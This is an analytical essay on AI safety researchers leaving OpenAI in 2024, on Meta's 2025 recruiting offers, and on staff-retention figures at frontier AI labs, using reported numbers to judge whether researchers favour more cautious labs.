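Members of the team and people close to it said that OpenAI did not keep its promise. Six people told *Fortune* that the team never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Four people told *The New Yorker* that the real share was between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines.

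The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last reading, a tiny share in the first year would not have broken the promise. But according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it reserved better hardware for work that made money.

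### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

Sutskever announced on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. That Friday, Leike explained his own resignation in a series of posts. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*), and complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

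Other accounts broadly support Leike. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the board tried to remove Altman, though another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever had stopped directing the team by then, and the sources said nobody else on it had enough influence to win the argument over resources. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had given staff only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which it launched the month Leike left.

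OpenAI closed the team that Friday, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They emphasised testing models in development more than theoretical work about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to placing safety researchers within the wider research organisation, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether safety would get enough priority there.

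Leike's complaint was partly about resources, and a capabilities researcher who couldn't get enough chips might have left too. He wanted OpenAI to become a "safety-first AGI company" and did not ask it to stop building artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI might have kept him by giving his team what it had promised, even if it had kept releasing products at the same speed. His resignation is stronger evidence that safety researchers want a lab to support their work than that they want it to slow down.

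On 28 May Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic, according to Mobile World Live. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, noted that his new job sounded almost identical to the old one and argued that a lab's commitment to safety might be starting to matter in the competition for researchers. Leike's is one of the easier moves to interpret because he changed employers without changing fields. Still, better support for his research may have attracted him as much as Anthropic's general reputation for caution. Anthropic was also developing frontier models, so he didn't have to give up access to them.

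### What departing staff could say

OpenAI had made it expensive for former employees to criticise the company. In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that its exit agreement forbade them from criticising it for the rest of their lives. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the passage of her report reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people this was probably worth millions of dollars, according to another part of Piper's report, which Willison quotes. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2017.

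Altman apologised. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He also said he had not known about the provision, but Vox then published documents that cast doubt on that claim. Gizmodo reported that senior executives had signed the restrictive terms, and Business Insider reported that Altman himself had signed papers in April 2023 for the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

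These terms make it hard to judge why people left before May 2024. William Saunders, a Superalignment researcher, resigned in February, and DailyAI's *OpenAI's superalignment meltdown* reported that an agreement apparently prevented him from discussing his reasons. A count of safety resignations made that spring could easily have missed him. In August, Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, wrote a letter about a proposed Californian AI law. They said they had resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI would develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*.

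Sutskever's farewell is harder to interpret. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was "both safe and beneficial", which Hetzner (2024) took to suggest that he was leaving for a personal project rather than over safety. But that confidence is hard to reconcile with his earlier report to the board on Altman. He may have changed his mind or wanted to leave on good terms.

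Kokotajlo's motives are much clearer. According to Transformer, he said he had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future. Whether or not OpenAI would have taken the equity, he risked losing a lot of money in order to speak, which few people would do over an ordinary disagreement with a manager.

### Where they went

The table lists 19 safety and policy staff who, according to news reports, left OpenAI in 2024. Many of the names come from Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Information on their later moves comes from Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* and PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. A dash means these reports give no reason for leaving or no next employer.

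| Name | Role at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | Stated reason | Next employer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-lead of Superalignment | May | Products took priority over safety; too little computing power | Anthropic | Goldman and Kahn; Lazzaro |
| John Schulman | Co-founder and alignment lead | August | – | Anthropic | Obsolete |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and co-lead of Superalignment | May | A personal project | His own start-up, to build safe superintelligent AI | Hetzner; The Decoder |
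| Lilian Weng | Safety lead | November | – | Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up | Obsolete |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly | No lab reported | Transformer |
| William Saunders | Superalignment researcher | February | Lost trust that OpenAI would develop AI safely | No lab reported | Transformer; The Decoder |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on readiness for general AI | October | Limits on publishing; could be more effective outside | Planned independent policy work | Obsolete; PC Gamer |
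| Rosie Campbell | Head of the Policy Frontiers team | After October | Brundage's departure and the end of his team; could be more effective outside | No lab reported | PC Gamer |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | April | Reportedly dismissed, accused of leaking | – | Transformer |
| Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment researcher | April | Reportedly dismissed, accused of leaking | – | Transformer |
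| Ryan Lowe | Alignment researcher | March | – | – | Transformer |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Policy researcher | April | – | – | Transformer |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov | Researchers on the safety of general AI | By August | – | – | Goldman |

Ten of the 19 fall into four groups. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, and Sutskever and Weng went to new companies. Kokotajlo, Saunders, Brundage and Campbell left the labs, though for Kokotajlo and Saunders the only evidence is the lack of any report that they joined another one. OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, so their departures don't count as moves toward or away from cautious labs. The company offered no public evidence against them, according to DailyAI, and insiders speculated that they had suffered for being allies of Sutskever.

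Anthropic received between two (11%) and 11 (58%) of the 19 people, depending on how many of the other nine joined it. The known cases probably understate its share. Three of the four people who left the labs had worked on policy or governance, which they could continue without access to a frontier model. Most of the nine were technical researchers, like Leike, and had more reason to want another lab's models and computing power. People who leave the industry to campaign or write about it are also easier to trace than those who quietly start a similar job elsewhere.

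The list also omits people who worked on the safety of existing products and left without press attention. Steven Adler, another former safety researcher, is not included because none of these reports gives his departure date.

### Kokotajlo's estimate

The best-known figure for the departures comes from Kokotajlo. In August 2024 he told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI remained. Fortune's headline called this "nearly half". In October the magazine wrote that "around half" of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had departed, which made his estimate sound like an established fact about a larger group.

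The estimate comes from one former employee, Kokotajlo, who had left four months earlier in protest. In the reply Goldman quoted, OpenAI's spokesperson praised the company's safety record but didn't give a different figure. Kokotajlo knew the people concerned and still had friends at the company, so he was in a good position to count them. But his count depends on whom he included. Kahn reported that the Superalignment team alone still had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it in May, after several of its researchers had already left. Kokotajlo's total of 30 therefore leaves little room for people working on similar problems in other teams.

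His estimate implies about 14 departures by August, while the table lists 16 people who had left by then. Some of them, such as O'Keefe, who worked on policy, may not have met his definition. Because the two numbers are close, the table probably includes most of the people he had in mind, though it lacks destinations for many of them.

Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and described people "individually giving up". He could not speak for all of them, but suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building general AI and not ready for the consequences. He had begun to consider leaving before the board crisis, which then convinced him to go. The safety researchers who left in 2024 had no common destination, unlike Anthropic's founders or the staff who threatened to join Microsoft.

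### Those who stayed

About half of the group Kokotajlo counted was still at OpenAI in August. He said some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar work, and other employees were responsible for the safety of existing models. Leike had ended his posts by asking OpenAI's employees to change its culture from within, so those who stayed were not necessarily satisfied.

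Some people stayed at the company but stopped working on safety, so they would not appear in a count of resignations. Aleksander Mądry led the Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes, until OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in 2025 and joined a healthcare team. The company told Obsolete that it had spread the preparedness work across several teams and put a long-serving employee, Sandhini Agarwal, in charge of the committee that oversees it. A former senior employee found Mądry's transfer especially alarming because for a time he had been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

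The group around Superalignment shrank quickly. Ten people, not counting administrative and communications staff, contributed to OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of grants for superalignment research. Transformer found that only three of them remained by mid-May 2024: Mądry, Burns and Nat McAleese. By the end of August, Burns had left too and Mądry was working on reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI created another team to promote its mission of making general AI benefit everyone, but it later disbanded that team and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Safety staff were still resigning in protest in 2026, as Mowshowitz describes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

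### Schulman's second move

Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work, was the most senior OpenAI researcher known to have followed Leike to Anthropic. He left in February 2025, after about six months, to join Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up that Murati had founded after leaving OpenAI. Weng joined it too. Schulman's departure weakens the evidence that researchers prefer a cautious lab, which had looked strong when Anthropic recruited two former leaders of OpenAI's alignment work within three months.

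Thinking Machines was an odd choice for anyone who shared Leike's grievance because Murati, according to Kahn, was one of the executives who decided to refuse his team's requests for computing power. But Fortune reported that she often had to settle disputes between OpenAI's safety researchers and its more commercial staff, so her former colleagues may have seen her as a mediator. Schulman and Weng had both worked with her for years and may simply have wanted to do so again, or to join a company early enough to influence what it built.

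Of the two people in the table known to have joined Anthropic, Leike stayed and became a co-leader of its Alignment Science team, while Schulman left within a year. Schulman's move shows that hiring a safety researcher from a rival doesn't guarantee keeping one. It was not talent flight, because Anthropic hadn't paused anything when he left, and there is too little evidence about the policies of the start-up he joined to call it less cautious than Anthropic.

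### How many chose a more cautious lab

Five people in the table publicly linked their resignations to safety or to preparing for general AI: Leike, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Brundage and Campbell. Only Leike is known to have joined a more cautious lab. The other four apparently joined no lab, and none of the five is known to have joined a less cautious one. There is too little evidence to say whether joining a more cautious lab or joining none was more common, because the destinations of seven researchers on Goldman's list are unknown. If all seven left over safety and joined Anthropic, eight people would have moved to the more cautious lab and four to none.

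Moving to a more cautious lab would not have suited everyone who left. Brundage wrote when he left that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for general AI, and he wanted more freedom to publish. Anthropic, as his employer, would also have had an interest in what he wrote. To recruit people like him, a cautious lab competes mainly with independent work, so it would have to offer something they cannot get outside a lab, such as access to unreleased models or influence over how the company uses them.

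OpenAI kept growing despite the losses. By October 2024 it had about 1,700 employees, more than twice as many as at the time of the staff revolt. Losing 14 or so safety researchers barely changed that total, though it removed about half of a small group with rare expertise. A chief executive who cared mainly about staying ahead of rivals could have accepted the loss, especially if the people who trained new models stayed. The 2024 departures are good reason to expect that a lab with a weak safety record will have trouble keeping its safety researchers, but they give little sign that its capabilities researchers would leave too.

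## Meta's pay offers of 2025 as a test of mission against money

The resignations of 2024 show where some safety researchers went, but not how much money would have changed their minds. Meta came close to testing that in the summer of 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to staff a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, by offering researchers at rival labs far more than they earned.

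Meta needed to pay extra to attract researchers. Reuters' *Zuckerberg Poached Long List of Top AI Talent for Meta* (2025) reported that its latest model, Llama 4, had disappointed users and that senior staff had left. Jackson's *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (2025) reported that by August only three of the 14 researchers who wrote the 2023 paper introducing Llama still worked at Meta. A researcher who turned Meta down therefore gave up money but also avoided a company whose models were behind, so refusals are weaker evidence about caution than they first appear.

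### How large the offers were

The best-known figure for Meta's offers comes from a competitor, OpenAI's Sam Altman. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025) reports that he said on a podcast on 17 June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million and even more in yearly pay. He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far. The following week Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was "just being dishonest", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*.

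Bosworth objected only to Altman's implication that everyone was getting such offers. He also said that Meta was filling a small number of leadership roles and that those people did "command a premium", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved from OpenAI, denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus, The Decoder reported. Altman probably exaggerated how common the largest offers were, but neither statement rules out a few of that size.

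Later reports gave higher totals. *Wired* put the best packages at up to $300 million over four years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's work on large models, got $200 million over several years. *The New York Times* reported a package of $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, another researcher, with up to $100 million of it in the first year. The highest figure was for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that his offer could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, which Meta disputed, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the press had misrepresented the company's packages "all over the place".

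Even the smallest of these packages was worth tens of millions of dollars a year, many times what an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab earned.

### How many people went

Machine-compiled lists are not useful for counting researchers' moves. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 moves between leading labs up to late August 2026, while its *The talent war runs one way* (2026) lists 14 for almost the same period.

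News reports from the first weeks of the campaign are a better guide. According to *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025), Zuckerberg's memo introducing the new group listed seven researchers from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. The list did not include Beyer and two of his OpenAI colleagues, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who bring OpenAI's losses to ten. Anthropic reportedly lost two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, though neither had updated his public profiles by August.

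The table compares these minimum counts with each lab's size. The staff numbers are round estimates for mid-2025, so the comparison is rough.

| Lab | Named moves to Meta | Approximate staff | Moves per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 6,000 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

Anthropic lost slightly fewer people than its size would predict when compared with OpenAI alone, but slightly more when Google DeepMind is included. Anthropic had about a quarter of its and OpenAI's combined staff, so it would be expected to lose three of the 12 people who left the two labs. It lost two, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. If the 12 had been drawn at random from the combined staff, Anthropic would have lost two or fewer about 39% of the time. With Google DeepMind included, Anthropic had a tenth of the staff and a seventh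 of the losses.

Google DeepMind's low rate probably doesn't reflect greater devotion to a mission. Fortune (2025) reported that it was enforcing clauses that barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months, so some people who accepted an offer that summer could not have started until 2026. Microsoft had also reportedly hired about two dozen DeepMind staff for a small fraction of what Meta was offering, with stock worth nearly $2 million for top engineers.

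A bigger problem is that nobody outside Meta knows how many offers it made at each lab. Two acceptances at Anthropic would suggest strong loyalty if Meta had approached 40 people there, but not if it had approached four. The number of offers can't be estimated from each lab's headcount, because Meta was looking for particular skills and had no reason to recruit evenly. OpenAI may have lost more people simply because it employed more of the researchers Meta wanted.

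### Why Amodei refused to match

Amodei told all of Anthropic's staff in a Slack message that the company would not match individual outside offers, according to *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* (Shibu, 2025). His main reason was fairness. He said on a podcast that an employee should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg's dart happened to land on their name. New recruits cannot negotiate Anthropic's offers either, according to Axios.

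He also thought the offers would fail. In his view, Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", namely agreement with a company's mission. He said some of the employees who had turned Meta down "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg".

Anthropic also had practical reasons to refuse to match Meta's offers. It was still unprofitable, and its annualised revenue was nearly $4.5 billion in July 2025, according to Big Technology. Paying 20 people $100 million each in one year would have used more than 40% of that. It would also have given other employees a reason to seek offers from Meta. A company with no interest in safety could have adopted the same policy for these reasons, although it might have had more trouble making it work.

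Altman told OpenAI's staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but in the same memo, as Semafor noted, he hinted that the company was reconsidering its pay. OpenAI later raised it. This gives some support to Amodei's account, because Anthropic refused to bid and still lost no larger a share of its staff than OpenAI did. The support is limited, since OpenAI raised its pay only after people had started to leave, and Anthropic's staff had another reason to stay.

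### What an Anthropic employee's shares were worth

In late July 2025 Anthropic was last valued at $61 billion. By 1 August it was close to raising money at $170 billion, which would make existing shares worth up to 2.8 times as much. By December it was worth $183 billion, according to Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. After its stock market listing in November 2026 it was worth $1.35 trillion, and the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial share price, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*.

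Anthropic's value rose about 22-fold between July 2025 and its listing. Without dilution, shares worth $4.5 million at the start would have grown to about $100 million, the size of the signing bonus Altman said Meta was offering. But Anthropic issued new shares to investors along the way. If that cut existing holders' stakes by a fifth, an employee would have needed about $5.6 million in shares to reach the same amount. For early staff with several million dollars in shares, turning down Meta may have cost nothing and could well have made them richer.

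Meta's own shares could not have offered the same prospect, because the company was already worth more than $1.8 trillion in June 2025 and a 22-fold rise would have taken it to about $40 trillion. It could offer certainty instead. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's packages included large cash bonuses and made up for shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving. A recruit could therefore recover what the old shares were worth that summer, but would give up any later rise in their value.

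None of Anthropic's staff knew in 2025 how far the shares would rise. Someone with $2 million in shares could foresee their value passing $5 million within weeks, but that was still far short of $100 million. To refuse on financial grounds, that person would have needed great confidence in Anthropic's future. Many employees probably had it, since they had bet their careers on the company and Amodei had been telling people for years that AI would keep improving quickly. The share price explains much better why an early engineer with a large stake would refuse than why somebody who had joined that spring, and whose shares had not yet vested, would do so.

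### What people give up for work they value

Labour economists have measured the trade-off between pay and mission in settings where the two motives are easier to separate. The classic study is Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Some companies let their researchers publish and choose some of their own projects, while others don't. Simply comparing salaries across these companies is misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money. Stern therefore surveyed biologists finishing their postdoctoral training who had received several job offers, and compared the offers each person received.

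Stern found that when the same scientist received several job offers, those with more scientific freedom paid less, by roughly a quarter for permission to publish. The difference disappeared when he compared offers to different people without adjusting for their ability. His sample was small and came from one field, but the design is convincing because the scientists were choosing between real jobs.

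Vanessa Burbano's *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016) addresses a company's ethics more directly. She posted short paid jobs on two online freelance marketplaces and told a random selection of workers about the employer's social responsibility. These workers asked for less money than those who saw the same job without that information, by as much as 44% in one of the experiments. The best performers were willing to give up the most. Because the workers were chosen at random, the message itself caused the difference. At Anthropic, the effect of a reputation for caution is harder to isolate because the company also has good models and rising shares.

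These effects are large for ordinary jobs but small beside Meta's offers. A scientist who accepts 25% less pay to work somewhere will leave for a raise of more than a third, and one who accepts 44% less will leave for a raise of nearly 80%. Amodei described tenfold differences in pay. If the studies' estimates applied directly, almost everyone at Anthropic who got such an offer should have accepted it. Either the people who refused cared far more about their employer's mission than Stern's biologists cared about publishing, or something else kept them there.

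Wealth is one candidate. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth matters about equally. On that assumption, an extra $100 million is worth nearly seven doublings to someone with $1 million but fewer than two to someone with $40 million, so the second person gives up less by putting principle first. Neither study included anyone that wealthy. Stern's biologists were about to earn their first proper salary, and Burbano's freelancers were bidding for small sums. The percentages are therefore of little use for rich researchers, but the finding that people will accept lower pay for work they believe in should carry over and may well be stronger.

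But rich people do not always behave as the assumption predicts. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers, told Axios that clients with very successful careers often still ask what would happen if their luck changed. An engineer with $40 million in one private company's shares might reasonably worry about that, and a large cash offer from Meta would have provided some protection.

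A biologist who publishes also gains a reputation that will help with the next job, so part of Stern's discount may be an investment in a career, whereas the benefits of a careful AI lab go mostly to other people. Burbano's study is more relevant here, but describing an employer's good works to a freelancer for a job lasting a few minutes or hours is very different from asking a researcher to spend four years at a lab.

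### The founders who went back to OpenAI

Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, shows that a refusal may not last long. In July 2025 *Wired* reported that members of her team had turned down packages from Meta worth between $200 million and $1 billion. Mint reported that Murati herself had refused $1 billion. If those reports are right, the start-up's staff had passed a harder test than Anthropic's staff had.

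Tulloch left for Meta before the end of the year. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. At least two more researchers were reportedly leaving, one for OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher in contact with the start-up's staff, who said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages".

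This claim comes from one anonymous source who no longer worked at OpenAI, and accounts of Zoph's departure conflict. Murati reportedly told her staff that she had dismissed him for unethical conduct. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees that she did not share those concerns and that Murati had fired Zoph after he said he was thinking of leaving. Simo also said the hiring had been under way for several weeks.

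Money was not the only attraction. Kahn and Goldman suggested the start-up might have had trouble getting enough chips for its research. It had released only one product, a tool for adapting existing models, and the lack of a clear direction had frustrated some staff, though the same source said this had improved. People used to releasing new models every few months may have missed doing so.

The start-up's rising value was not enough to keep them. Investors had valued it at about $12 billion in July 2025, and by late that year it was discussing a new funding round at $50 billion. On paper, its founders were in much the same position as early Anthropic employees. But a young company with no widely available model might never go public, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both talking about listing within a year or two. If shares helped to keep Anthropic's staff, it was probably because the staff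 expected to be able to sell them.

Thinking Machines had no particular reputation for caution, so these moves don't show safety-minded people choosing money over safety. Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, is harder to reconcile with the recruiting argument. Sutskever had said the company might not release anything until it found a much better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable, which is about as cautious a plan as any lab has announced. Meta still hired its co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross, so a safety mission did not fully protect the company from poaching, though one executive's choice is weak evidence about researchers.

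By the following summer Zoph and Metz had moved again. Zoph left OpenAI for Google DeepMind in August 2026, according to CNA's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, and Metz went to Meta, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). If Metz was among those who turned Meta down in July 2025, he joined it 13 months later. A lab considering a long pause should be wary of treating the 2025 refusals as promises to stay, since its staff made them while the work was going well and their shares were rising.

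## What hiring and retention figures show

Meta's campaign produced too few named moves to show which labs keep their staff best, but two companies have collected larger datasets. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used public LinkedIn profiles to compare how long people stay at several AI companies. Zeki Data, a British data company, counted arrivals and departures among technical staff in 2026. Anthropic had the best results in both.

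Neither SignalFire nor Zeki appears to own part of a frontier lab. SignalFire invests in young companies that apply AI, and lists no lab among its notable investments. But it uses the same data to help those companies recruit, so a striking result is good advertising. Zeki also stands to benefit from striking results, and Zeki Data (2025) described its records of technology specialists as the most accurate ever created.

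### Who was still there after two years

SignalFire calculated the share of employees who stayed at each company for two years, counting only people who had joined at least two years earlier. Jackson describes them as people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Nolan wrote in 2025 that the rate covered employees hired over the previous two years, but most of them could not yet have completed two years.

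Anthropic retained 80% of the group over two years. If people left at the same rate in both years, it lost about 11% of those remaining each year, since the square root of 0.80 is about 0.89. This yearly rate is easier to compare with other figures.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied attrition per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
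| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

Whether 11% is low depends on the rate at ordinary technology companies. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that just over 52% of engineers at the companies it studied stayed for four years, which means about 15% left each year. Anthropic's retention was somewhat better than that and OpenAI's somewhat worse. SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at only about 9%, but that figure includes long-serving engineers, who are probably less likely to leave than recent recruits.

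Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in retention is too small to mean anything. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023. If about 120 people had joined by the cut-off, 24 left within two years, and three more departures would have lowered Anthropic's retention rate to 77.5%, just below DeepMind's. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much harder to attribute to chance.

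The two-year rate also misses some of the departures that matter most here. Sutskever and Schulman helped found OpenAI in 2015, so their resignations in 2024 did not affect the rate. Anyone who joined in 2021 and resigned in protest three years later counts as retained. If a company lays someone off after a year, that counts as a loss even if the person wanted to stay.

SignalFire's 2026 report describes the kinds of staff that six labs employ as a group, but does not update the retention rates. The 80% figure therefore still describes people who joined Anthropic by early 2023, when it was a tiny company that had just released its first product. Very few of its current employees joined that early.

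### Arrivals for every departure

According to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, SignalFire also found in August 2025 that Anthropic had hired 2.68 engineers for every one who left over a single year, a slightly higher ratio than OpenAI's. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were still too small and too new for anyone to assess their retention easily.

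*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people at ten companies. Zeki used public information to count researchers, engineers and other technical staff, but not managers or executives. It found much larger differences between the labs.

| Company | Hires per departure among engineers, year to mid-2025, from Mint | Hires per departure among research and advanced engineering staff, from Nolan |
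|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |
| Google | 1.17 (whole company) | About 2 (DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) |

Both columns rank the companies in the same order, but the two figures for Anthropic can't describe the same thing. If 11% of its engineers left in a year and it hired 2.68 for each one who left, its engineering staff would have grown by only about 18%. Anthropic was growing many times faster, from fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to *Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that draws on CNN.

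Job titles may explain some of the discrepancy. Many people who build models at the labs call themselves a "member of technical staff", a title Zeki counted. SignalFire counted software engineers, machine-learning engineers and people in similar jobs but excluded ambiguous titles, so it may have missed much of Anthropic's research staff. Zeki's ratio fits Anthropic's growth far better.

A ratio of 22 sounds like extraordinary loyalty, but it depends as much on hiring as on departures. With the lab's growth rate, one can separate the two. Call the yearly growth in headcount *g*, the number of hires per departure *r*, and the share of the opening staff who leave during the year *d*. The lab hires *r* × *d* and loses *d*, so it grows by (*r* − 1) × *d*. Therefore:

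*d* = *g* / (*r* − 1)

Nolan reports Zeki's figures for growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 as about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. With 22 hires per departure, Anthropic gains 21 people for each one who leaves, so 152% growth implies yearly departures of about 7% of its opening headcount. OpenAI's 5.7 hires per departure give a net gain of 4.7, which implies departures of about 21%. OpenAI's technical staff therefore seem to have left at nearly three times the rate of Anthropic's, a large difference but a smaller one than the hiring ratios suggest before allowing for growth.

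This calculation can be badly wrong because it combines average growth rates since 2022 with ratios for 2025. DeepMind's growth averaged 27%, for example, but its ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. With that growth rate, the earlier ratio implies that 2.5% of its staff left each year, and the later one implies 27%.

The estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI are probably more reliable. Anthropic grew from just under 1,000 employees to 5,300 in 21 months, or about 160% a year. That is close to Zeki's figure, though the headcount includes sales and office staff. The estimate for OpenAI would drop to about 11% if the company's growth had slowed to 50% in 2025. But OpenAI grew from about 1,700 employees in October 2024 to roughly 3,000 in mid-2025, so a slowdown that sharp is unlikely.

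Fast growth also makes any lab look better at keeping people, because people rarely quit a job they have just started. Investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that half of Anthropic's employees had been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). That is plausible, since a company growing by 160% a year doubles roughly every nine months. No more than a fifth of the people at Anthropic in September 2026 could have joined before 2025. Nobody yet knows how long the rest will stay, with or without a pause.

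### Moves from OpenAI and DeepMind to Anthropic

In SignalFire's most quoted finding, engineers were eight times more likely to move directly from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. At first sight, this is the best statistical evidence that researchers prefer a cautious lab.

Far more engineers can move from one lab to another than the other way even if nobody prefers either lab. Suppose an established lab has 3,000 engineers and hires 600 in a year, while a young one has 300 and hires 480. Both lose 10% of their engineers, so 300 people leave the established lab and 30 leave the young one. If everyone who leaves picks at random from 6,000 vacancies across the industry, about eight engineers will move from the established lab to the young one for every one who moves the other way.

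The young lab has 8% of the vacancies, so it gets 24 of the 300 people who leave the established lab. The established lab has 10% of the vacancies, so it gets three of the 30 who leave the young one. Moves toward the young lab therefore outnumber moves the other way by 8 to 1, even though every engineer was equally likely to quit and picked their next job at random. The numbers are also so small that one more move to the established lab would lower the ratio to 6 to 1.

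If both labs lose staff at the same rate, the ratio of moves between them depends only on how much each one hires for its size. The young lab hired 160% of its opening headcount and the established lab hired 20%, so the ratio is eight to one. The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how lopsided the real moves would have been if engineers had had no preference.

In 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha. If each also replaced 10% of the staff it started the year with, Anthropic hired about 2.6 people per initial employee and OpenAI about 1.15. Those rates predict 2.3 moves to Anthropic for each move to OpenAI. Zeki's longer-term growth rates, with the same 10% added, predict 1.5 moves to Anthropic for each move to OpenAI and 4.4 for each move to DeepMind.

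| Moves compared | Ratio expected from hiring alone | Ratio found by SignalFire |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to Anthropic, against the reverse | 1.5 to 2.3 | 8 |
| DeepMind to Anthropic, against the reverse | 4.4 | Nearly 11 |

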